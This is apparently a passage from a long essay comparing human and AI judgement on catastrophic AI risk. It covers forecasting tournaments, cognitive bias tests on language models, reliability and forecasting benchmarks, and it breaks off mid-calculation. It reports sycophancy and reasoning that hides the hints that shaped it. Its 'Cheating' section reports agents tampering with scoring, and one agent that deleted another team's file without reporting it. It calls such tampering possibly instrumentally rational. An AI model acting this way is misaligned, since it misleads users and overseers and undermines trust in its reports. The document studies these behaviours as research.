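By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the groups' accuracy on those questions. Overall, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse.

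Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three standard AI tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
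| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts clearly did better on these four outcomes, but this is weaker evidence than four independent successes would be. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that would probably get all four wrong.

The superforecasters came closer than the experts on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate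 on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The results therefore seem to reflect how fast each group tends to expect technology to change, more than superior insight on either side.

Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the existing trend, each did at least as well as the typical individual forecaster. Such rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. For the same reason, these questions are a poor test of how well someone can judge whether something unprecedented will happen.

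Learning that they had underestimated AI progress would have a limited effect on superforecasters' estimates of the danger, judging by their own figures. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, they put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% if AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070. The same people had earlier put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.225%. The experts who answered went from 2% to 6%. These comparisons are rough because the follow-up question didn't name AI as the cause. Even when both groups assumed that the technology would arrive, the experts' estimate was six times as high.

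### Do better judges worry less?

The tournament offers two ways to compare the quality of people's judgement with their beliefs about the danger, and they give different results. The first is accuracy on the 38 questions, which the institute found had almost no correlation with estimates of any long-run risk, including the risk from AI. With so few questions, a weak link could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign that the more accurate forecasters tended to give higher or lower estimates.

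The second is reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts. People who did well on it gave lower estimates of risk. Among the best fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the best fifth of experts it was 0.24%, which is lower than the median for superforecasters as a whole. Hadshar notes some evidence that people with this skill are also more accurate on short-run questions, and thinks it might justify giving the lower figures more weight.

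That would put a lot of trust in a test of how well people know their colleagues. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say. They scored higher because they were better at predicting what other superforecasters would say, and they are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. Also, most people use their own opinion as a guide to what others think, so anyone with an unusually high estimate will tend to predict the group badly, whether or not the estimate is right.

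Neither measure is a test of intelligence, cognitive reflection or actively open-minded thinking, so the result can't show how those traits relate to worry about AI. But it is relevant to the advice to trust people with a good forecasting record, because good forecasters also disagree with each other. In the summer of 2022, the tournament's superforecasters were settling on a probability of about 2% for a catastrophe caused by AI, while users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave 6% on a similar question. By the following summer, the Metaculus estimate was 15%. Alexander suspects that the site attracts people who already worry about such risks.

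*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety. Those who knew least were also the least concerned. Here too, learning about these ideas could make experts more concerned, but it could just as well be that concerned experts are more likely to learn about them. The survey does show that AI experts have very different kinds of knowledge, and that an average of their views depends heavily on whom the organisers invite.

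The tournament's experts were an unusual selection, since about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. Commenters on the institute's announcement pointed out the 42% figure and also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out along the way, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have cared more about these dangers than those who left.

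### A larger panel in 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make monthly forecasts. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

Experts and superforecasters now hardly differ on the pace of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May, when both groups gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. This meant a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all desk work, at no more than five times the cost. If it happens, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete, with 80%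 success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

In the summer of 2025, the panel rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale, and many of the same people did so again in 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. So superforecasters do change their minds about AI in response to events, regardless of what they thought of their opponents' arguments in 2022.

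Some of these are forecasts of what the panel will conclude, which isn't quite the same as forecasting what AI will do. The institute once confused the two in *Introducing LEAP*, its first post about the panel, and revised the post after critics pointed out the error.

In the next round, in May and June 2026, experts estimated the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median estimates for two imagined worlds, one in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant and one in which it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work.

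| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The tournament's AI experts had put this risk at 12% by 2100 without assuming rapid progress. The newer panel's median is lower even in the rapid-progress scenario, and in the slow-progress scenario it is close to the superforecasters' 2022 estimate. The questions weren't identical and were asked four years apart, but progress in that time was faster than either group had expected, which should have raised the estimate. The most likely reason for the difference is that the tournament recruited unusually worried experts, which would also explain part of the gap between experts and superforecasters.

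Both groups on the panel think AI will probably cause a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance at 62%, and the median superforecaster at 70%. In their written reasons, forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether early disasters would frighten governments into acting before a much larger one. This was also one of the main disputes between the sceptics and the worried group in 2023, and knowing how AI systems work does little to resolve it.

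### Using two conflicting numbers

The experts in the tournament knew more about the technology, and the superforecasters had shown better judgement on questions that mostly closed within two years. Both groups were capable and had time and encouragement to think, but their final estimates of the danger still differed by a factor of eight. An outsider therefore can't settle the question by asking what capable people think.

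The two groups could both be rational. As in the study of the handgun ban, people can reason well from different starting points and still end up far apart. At least one of the estimates must be far from the best anyone could make with the available evidence, but that doesn't show who reasoned badly, since people can also reach a good estimate by luck or by copying their friends.

Some of the gap may come from expressing ignorance as a single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die. You know that one side has a star and two don't, but you haven't seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. Two people with the same information might therefore answer 17% and 67%, depending on whether they report what they can support or what they can't exclude. A sceptic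 who wants demonstrations is doing something like the first, and a worried person who thinks about what could go wrong is doing something like the second.

Averaging the two groups' forecasts is one way to settle the disagreement, and it has some support. The median of the tournament's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate on the 38 resolved questions than the typical individual was. But averaging works by cancelling errors that point in different directions, and people who share a worldview tend to share its errors. The result also depends on the method. The ordinary average of 3% and 0.38% is 1.7%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which some forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is 1.1%. Weighting every participant equally would move the result towards the superforecasters, because 88 of them answered the question and only 29 AI experts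 did.

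## Do more capable AI systems make fewer errors of reasoning?

Able, well-informed people disagree about the danger from AI, so some may want a more capable AI system to judge it. Whether they should rely on one depends partly on whether it avoids the errors that psychologists have found in people. Researchers have given many of the same tests to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

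The results are similar to those for people. Larger and newer models make far fewer errors of some kinds but have improved much less on others. The newest models in these bias tests, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, had successors by the end of 2026, so the tests may overstate how error-prone the best current models are.

### Giving a bias test to a model

Researchers usually write two versions of a question that differ only in something that shouldn't matter. In a test of anchoring, for example, one version might mention an irrelevant number before asking for an estimate. A model's answers vary from one try to the next, so researchers ask each version several times and compare the averages. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, calculated the bias as

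s = k × (T − C) ÷ (n − 1)

where C is the average answer to the plain version, T is the average answer to the version with the trap, and n is the number of options on the answer scale. The value of k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means the mistake people tend to make. Suppose there are 11 options, and the average answer is 5.0 without the irrelevant number and 6.6 with it. The score is then 1.6 ÷ 10 = 0.16. A score of zero means the trap made no difference, and a negative score means it pushed the model the opposite way from people.

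In one respect this works better on models than on people, because a person would remember the first version when they saw the second. A model can answer each version in a separate conversation, with no memory of the other, so researchers can measure a single model's bias quite precisely.

But models' training data includes discussions of the famous tests. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, gave six models a seven-question version of the cognitive reflection test, and all six got every question right, while people average 21%. The bat-and-ball problem and similar questions are widely discussed online, so these scores may show little more than that the models had seen the answers.

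Zhou and colleagues checked for memorization by changing the names and numbers in three tests, and the scores of eight models barely changed. That isn't very reassuring, because a memorized shortcut can still work with new numbers. In one problem, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake, and the question is when it covered half. A model that has learned that the answer is one day earlier can say 23 for a 24-day lake as easily as 47 for the original.

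Keeping a puzzle's logic but changing its story is a harder test. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) did this with well-known probability puzzles, and average scores fell by more than 20%. Some of the stronger models still recognised the original puzzle, so the effect of familiarity could be larger than the measured drop.

They also altered the Monty Hall problem so that the famous answer is wrong. In the usual version, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with an animal behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins two times out of three. In the altered version, the contestant wants one particular sheep, because a billionaire will pay a fortune for it. The other two doors hide a car and an ordinary sheep. The host, who doesn't know that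 either sheep is special, opens an unchosen door that hides a sheep, picking at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary one.

If the contestant's own door hides the valuable sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, there was only a 50% chance of that. And it can't hide the ordinary sheep. The chance that the first choice was right is therefore

(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

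and the contestant should stay. Several models said to switch.

Questionnaires about thinking style have a different problem because they record a model's description of itself. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, six models scored between 0.71 and 0.79 out of 1 on actively open-minded thinking, and people averaged 0.72. The same models scored between 0.33 and 1.00 on an abstract version of the Wason card task. One of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 1.00 for describing itself as a rational thinker, but only 0.44 on a test of causal reasoning, where people averaged 0.82. The instructions began "Please act like a participant in this survey", so some answers may be imitations of what a person would say rather than self-descriptions.

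The bias blind spot test is a questionnaire too. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, showed a larger blind spot than people did, scoring 0.63 against a human average of 0.75 (higher is better). The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored close to the human average. But GPT-4o was also less prone than people to most of the decision-making biases in the study. As with able people, a model that is less biased than average is correct to say so.

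### Do larger models do better?

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and collected over 2.8 million answers. With help from psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios, filled in each one 25 different ways, and asked each resulting question at five levels of detail. A program then sorted the answers into biased, unbiased and unrelated. Averaged across the eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

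The Qwen models allow a fairly clean comparison because they come in many sizes. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The table shows the percentage of biased answers, calculated from the scores that Knipper and colleagues published. The last column is for QwQ-32B, also from Alibaba, which was trained to reason at length before answering.

| Bias | 0.5 billion parameters | 32 billion | 72 billion | 32 billion, reasoning |
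|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 36% | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| Confirmation bias | 60% | 8% | 9% | 1% |
| Anchoring | 44% | 28% | 24% | 22% |
| Framing | 70% | 40% | 44% | 18% |
| Loss aversion (weighing losses more than gains) | 59% | 34% | 37% | 23% |
| Reading good or bad into ambiguous events | 79% | 29% | 36% | 13% |
| Blaming character, not circumstances | 54% | 42% | 33% | 38% |
| Judging by stereotype | 57% | 60% | 60% | 41% |
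| Average | 57% | 31% | 31% | 20% |

Availability and confirmation bias almost disappear in the larger models. Anchoring and framing fall a lot but remain common, and judging by stereotype doesn't improve with size. Increasing size from 32 to 72 billion parameters didn't change the average. Knipper and colleagues saw the same levelling-off across the other models, and they expect further progress to depend more on how developers train models than on size.

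The stereotype result is less worrying than it looks because the scoring is questionable. In one example, you meet an electrician and a therapist. One is wearing overalls and boots, the other a shirt and dress trousers, and you have to say which is the therapist. Knipper and colleagues count "the one in the shirt" as biased because they consider each person equally likely to be the therapist. But as long as electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, the clothes are evidence, and "the one in the shirt" is the better answer. Some of the 60% may therefore be good reasoning.

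Zhou and colleagues found the same broad improvement with different tests, mostly on models released between 2022 and 2024. On their tests from cognitive science, people averaged 0.58 overall, GPT-4o scored 0.68, o1 scored 0.77 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.79. The newer models still did badly on some tests. GPT-4o was worse than people at judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion sounds believable (0.50 against 0.63), though both DeepSeek models got this entirely right. On the illusion of control (overestimating one's influence over events), o1 and both DeepSeek models scored zero, while people averaged 0.59. The models' scores on this test were all 0, 0.5 or 1, so it probably had very few questions, and a zero may mean only one or two wrong answers.

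Expertise in one field doesn't guarantee good general reasoning either. In *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave six models 1,000 questions from the American bar exam, and also Wason, conjunction and base-rate problems. They report that legal skill carried over to the reasoning problems only to a limited extent. But six models are too few to estimate a correlation with any confidence, and the best of them, GPT-4, is now several generations old.

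### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out their working, sometimes at length, before they answer. In Stanovich's terms, this looks like the effortful thinking that can override a default response, so it ought to reduce bias.

In the table, the reasoning model did better than the ordinary model of the same size on all eight biases. Knipper and colleagues conclude that reasoning clearly helps only with framing. Framing does show the largest gain, but the benefit in this pair seems broader. Other pairs show less benefit. A reasoning model that DeepSeek built from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave biased answers 26% of the time, the same as Llama 3.3 at that size. Models also differ in ways other than how much they reason, so comparisons like these can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

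Kraishan tried to isolate the effect of reasoning by varying how much the same model reasoned. The test used 30 scenarios about management decisions, five for each of six biases, and seven models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The limit on each reasoning model's reasoning varied from 0 to 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Across 12,350 answers, bias didn't reliably shrink in any model as its reasoning got longer. The reasoning models were slightly more biased than the ordinary ones, by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

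The experiment tested a narrower range of reasoning lengths than its design suggests. Kraishan checked how much the models actually reasoned, and raising the limit often made no difference. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whatever the limit was. The DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models averaged between 1,000 and 1,700 tokens regardless of the limit. Only the Claude model reasoned more as the limit rose, reaching an average of 620 tokens, or a few paragraphs. The results don't show what happens when a model reasons for many pages.

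Kraishan also found that anchoring was the only one of the six biases that ran in the human direction, with an average score of 0.16. Framing ran in the opposite direction in all seven models, with an average of −0.34. People tend to play safe when they read about gains and gamble when they read about losses, but the models leaned the other way. This is still an error, because the wording changed the answer when it shouldn't have. Confirmation bias, loss aversion and escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing plan because of what has already been put into it) also leaned opposite to the human direction in every model, but each was tested with only five scenarios, so those results could be due to the choice of scenarios. Availability had almost no effect.

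One possible explanation, which Kraishan offers only as a hypothesis, is that developers train models to give answers people consider rational, and this training has overshot. That would affect how to read other studies. For example, Knipper and colleagues counted only answers that fit the human bias, so a model that overcorrected for framing would have looked unbiased in their data.

Longer reasoning seems to help more on problems whose answers a model can work out. Avena and colleagues tested models from eight companies, each with and without its reasoning mode, on 50 textbook probability problems and 20 counterintuitive ones. The average score was 0.96 on the textbook problems and 0.59 on the counterintuitive ones. Reasoning made little difference on the textbook problems but improved almost every model's score on the counterintuitive ones. GPT-5.4 with reasoning did best on the counterintuitive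 problems, scoring 0.84.

The evidence suggests that language models can reason very well, but that a problem's familiar appearance can still lead them to the wrong method. Avena and colleagues' conclusion that models are not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners is too strong. They didn't give the problems to people, who would probably find many of them hard too, and their average includes models with reasoning switched off. Since the study, models have also contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

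### Can instructions remove a bias?

Telling a model to avoid a bias reduces some biases but makes others worse. In the study by Knipper and colleagues, more detailed questions cut availability errors from 28% to 13%. But the rate of blaming a person's character instead of their circumstances rose from 33% to as much as 48%, perhaps because the extra detail drew more attention to the misleading part of the story.

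*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in three models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5). In opinion questions, the models picked whichever option came first 77% to 79% of the time, where chance would give 37%. Instructions to ignore the order greatly reduced this. But for biases of judgement, such as anchoring and base-rate neglect, the instructions lowered accuracy by 4.4%.

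Kraishan tried a more specific instruction to reduce anchoring, asking for every number in the question to be restated before answering. The bias fell in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, or about a tenth, and the drop wasn't quite statistically significant.

Huang and colleagues also identified patterns in the models' internal activity that accompany each kind of bias, then subtracted those patterns while the models were answering, which nobody can do to a person. This cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. Llama lost almost none of its ability on other tests, but correcting Qwen's biases of judgement lowered its scores on them by up to 19 percentage points. So it may be possible to remove a bias directly, though doing so sometimes damages other abilities.

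### Agreeing with the user

Language models also tend to agree with users, even when the users are wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. It probably comes partly from training, because developers reward models for answers that people rate highly, and people often like to hear that they are right.

Avena and colleagues tested models on probability problems with a wrong answer added as the user's own opinion. When the user gave only the wrong answer, the models' scores fell by 11% on average. When the user added a faulty argument written by the researchers, scores fell by 7%. When the argument came from another model that had got the same problem wrong, scores fell by 34%, which would lower a score of 0.60 to about 0.40.

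All the models did worse when given the misleading suggestions, and the most accurate ones weren't reliably the most resistant. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best at solving the problems unaided but were very vulnerable to another model's faulty argument. The reasoning mode had helped with the puzzles themselves but gave no clear protection against the suggestions.

Giving weight to a user's opinion can be rational, because users often have information that the model lacks. In these problems, though, the model had everything it needed to work out the answer. The 34% figure is also a problem for plans to have AI systems check each other's work, since a wrong argument from one model seems to be especially convincing to another.

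A user's bias doesn't usually make a model's answers biased in the same way. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) tested this by giving models messages that displayed a particular bias. In older models such as GPT-4o, most of these messages had little effect or even made the model less biased. The main exception was the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A model may therefore avoid copying most of a user's biases but still accept an optimistic schedule.

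Sycophancy raises the question of whether models also engage in motivated reasoning. The closest evidence comes from studies of the reasoning that models write out. Kraishan describes a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and others in which models' answers depended on a hint in the question, but the models gave plausible explanations that didn't mention it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and others found that reasoning models also usually failed to mention the hints that had influenced them.

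This resembles a person who settles on an answer first and finds the reasons afterwards. But it doesn't show that a model favours conclusions that suit it, because the hints were cues that happened to be in the question. The low rates of confirmation bias don't settle the matter either. A typical scenario tests whether the model will go along with a user who assumes that an illness is flu. That belief is the user's, and people show the most myside bias about their own convictions. A better test would follow Kahan's gun-control experiment. Researchers would give a model the same table of figures several times, with the correct answer sometimes agreeing and sometimes conflicting with views that its training had favoured, and compare its accuracy in the two cases.

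### Right once or right every time

Most tests of AI measure something closer to a model's best performance than to its typical performance, such as whether it can solve a very hard problem at least once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models solve easy problems. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

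The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But when the researchers required a model to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the same five averaged only 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score by this standard, 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). The least consistent model's best-case score on groups was 80 percentage points higher than its score for getting them right every time.

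Ordinary occasional mistakes can produce a drop of this size. If a model answers each question correctly 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will answer four in a row correctly about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). An error rate of a few percent therefore quickly becomes a problem in work with many steps.

The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text, so the exam isn't mainly a test of reasoning. The comparison with people's typical performance is also loose, because the models were always given a clear question and didn't have to notice a problem for themselves.

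A model can also be consistently wrong. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested how well 12 models could trace changes in land use through satellite images, giving each model the same 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 got 193 right every time and 20 wrong every time, with mixed results on only 13. GPT-6 Luna, the least consistent model, had mixed results on 100. GPT-6.1 Sol was slightly more consistent than Opus, with mixed results on 11, but it got 31 wrong every time. Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer can correct occasional slips, but not errors that the model makes every time, such as biases.

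### Cheating

A model's behavior depends on more than its capabilities. The AI security company Gray Swan publishes the results of its safety tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents, models that carry out work on a computer by themselves, cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which each one cheated. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), Faisal reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating included tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. For example, one agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

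Differences in capability alone probably don't explain such a wide range. All of these models can do complicated tasks, and Gemini 4 Neon, also from Google, cheated in only 8.0% of runs. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that a developer's training choices matter a lot. But capability may still have some effect, since GPT-6.2 Astra also did best on Humanity's First Exam.

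An AI agent can cheat without being irrational. If training has rewarded it for high scores, tampering with the scoring can be a very effective way to get them, and the agent may need an accurate picture of the task to do this. The tampering could even count as instrumentally rational, because it serves the agent's own goals. Those goals differ from what the person who assigned the work wanted, and a test of reasoning errors wouldn't have revealed the difference.

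## Would a smarter AI system judge catastrophic risk correctly?

To judge catastrophic risk correctly, an AI system would have to estimate the probability well, give the harm proper weight and act on the result. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. An actuary can work out how many people a product will kill without caring about them, and a doctor who knows and dreads what cigarettes do may still smoke. Greater capability should help most with estimating the probability.

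### Why a capable system might estimate well

Accurate beliefs are useful for almost any goal. A system that runs a shipping company and one that looks for new antibiotics both do better if they know how likely a war or a pandemic is, and neither benefits from false beliefs. People sometimes do benefit, if Kahan is right that a false belief can keep them on good terms with their friends. A language model has no friendships to protect, but developers train it partly on people's approval, and sycophancy suggests that this training can also reward false beliefs.

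Accuracy helps a system only where mistakes would hurt its performance. A system that writes software all day will do the job equally well whether it puts the risk of human extinction this century at 0.1% or 20%, so nothing in its work would correct a bad estimate.

Developers can also train for accuracy directly. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, describes two ways. The easier one is to correct a model's probabilities afterwards. If the events it called 80% likely have happened 70% of the time, a formula turns its next 80% into 70%. Such a correction improved the Brier scores of forecasting bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, a small but reliable gain. The other is to train a model on questions that already have answers. The company Mantic did this with an open OpenAI model, which then matched Google's much stronger Gemini 3 Pro on past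 questions. Such tests tend to overstate a system's accuracy, because news of the outcome can leak into what it reads.

### Level with the best humans on short questions

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, avoids that leak by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, superforecasters still led. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101, when the superforecasters had 0.081. (This version of the score runs from 0 to 1, so always saying 50% gets 0.25.)

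The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has criticised the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though teamwork and updating are a large part of what makes them good. The AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions are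 about weather, sport or finance, where quick access to data matters more than judgement, and that if the institute tests enough systems, one will eventually pass the human score by luck. Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest, but anyone can check these facts about the benchmark, and the institute had already listed the ageing human baseline among its caveats.

The company also objects that the systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows participants the current price on market questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of .994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the prices their makers had seen. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On a scale where always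 saying 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own simple models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9.

Those simple models had no access to news, so the 51.5 understates what a well-equipped system can do without market prices. Still, relying on prices would be a serious weakness in a system that judges extinction risk. No market can price extinction reliably, since nobody could collect the winnings.

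Metaculus runs a tournament that meets most of these objections. Ten of its best human forecasters, the Pros, answer the same new questions as the bots, discuss them with one another, and keep their forecasts hidden from the bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains the scoring. On a question that turns out to be a yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

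so zero means a tie. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the right answer only e^(−0.20), or about 82%, as much probability as the Pros did. The table gives the average scores that Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports, with the same conversion. The conversion is only a rough guide, because some questions asked for a number instead of a yes or no.

| Season | Bot team's score | Probability on the right answer, relative to the Pros |
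|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The summer difference is not statistically significant (P = .935). That doesn't prove the teams are equally good, and four of the ten Pros each beat every bot. But in a separate Metaculus contest that summer, bots at one point held five of the top ten places, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports this and admits that a year earlier he thought language models couldn't compete. He now works with an AI forecasting company, so he isn't a neutral observer, but the tournament scores support his change of view.

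The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best humans on questions that close within a few months. Good Judgment cited the Pros' "large margin" over the bots as late as July, but that margin has since disappeared.

### Choosing the right experiment

Judging a new technology takes more than forecasting. It also requires deciding what evidence to collect and what to conclude from it, and AI systems have caught up with experts on some of these tasks too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model on. Each model only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent, the same one for every model, wrote and ran the code, so the models' programming skill couldn't decide the outcome. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt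 on each problem was used as the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert, so a result that took the expert 40 hours would typically have taken the model about 17. This estimate comes from only eight problems, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months.

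The models were also getting better at predicting the results of experiments. On 1,173 experiments, the best model's error was halfway between that of a naive guess (that the next score will equal the last) and the smallest error possible given random variation.

They were worse than the experts at telling a real result from a fluke, which matters a great deal for judging risk. The people who made the best human attempts first measured how much a score varies when nothing has changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment to check whether a result was real.

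### When nobody can check the answer

Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, clear scores, and the forecasting tournaments also depend on questions that can be settled soon. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks like these and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

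This suggests an argument against trusting AI systems to judge catastrophic risk. Training rewards answers that somebody can check soon, which rules out estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100. So training won't make such estimates accurate, however capable the systems become.

The first two steps are mostly right, but the conclusion follows only if skill gained on checkable questions doesn't transfer to other questions. In people, some of it does. Physicists learn on problems with answers at the back of the book and then do research. A gap can also widen while both sides improve, if one improves faster.

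*TasteVal* includes a small experiment on whether models can judge their own progress. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the models' scores. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the human experts never tried this harder version. But the newer model kept roughly the same relative advantage. It was about eight times as efficient as the older one when the models could see their scores and about nine times as efficient when they couldn't.

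That is evidence against the strong form of the argument, but it doesn't extend to judging extinction risk. The hidden scores still existed, and both models coped by building their own test sets, sometimes from public data that resembled what they expected the real test to contain. A similar test set for extinction risk would need data on planets that did and didn't survive advanced AI, which nobody can collect.

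Researchers could instead grade a model's answers to uncheckable questions against expert opinion. Anthropic has built a benchmark called TASTE from AI safety researchers' preferences on 92 pairs of research proposals, and estimates that other researchers would agree with its labels 77% of the time. In a discussion of the benchmark, one of its creators doubts that improving on one such benchmark will carry over easily to others, and thinks models would already be much stronger if it did. For catastrophic risk, the answers would also depend on whose opinions the model learned to match. A model that accurately imitated the AI experts in the 2022 tournament would put the risk of extinction about eight times as high as one that accurately imitated the superforecasters.

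### Very small probabilities

Even perfect feedback on ordinary questions might leave a model badly wrong about rare events. If the true chance of something is q and a forecaster says p, the expected cost of the error in Brier points, on the scale from 0 to 2, is 2(p − q)². Suppose the truth is 0.38% and the forecaster says 3%. The cost is

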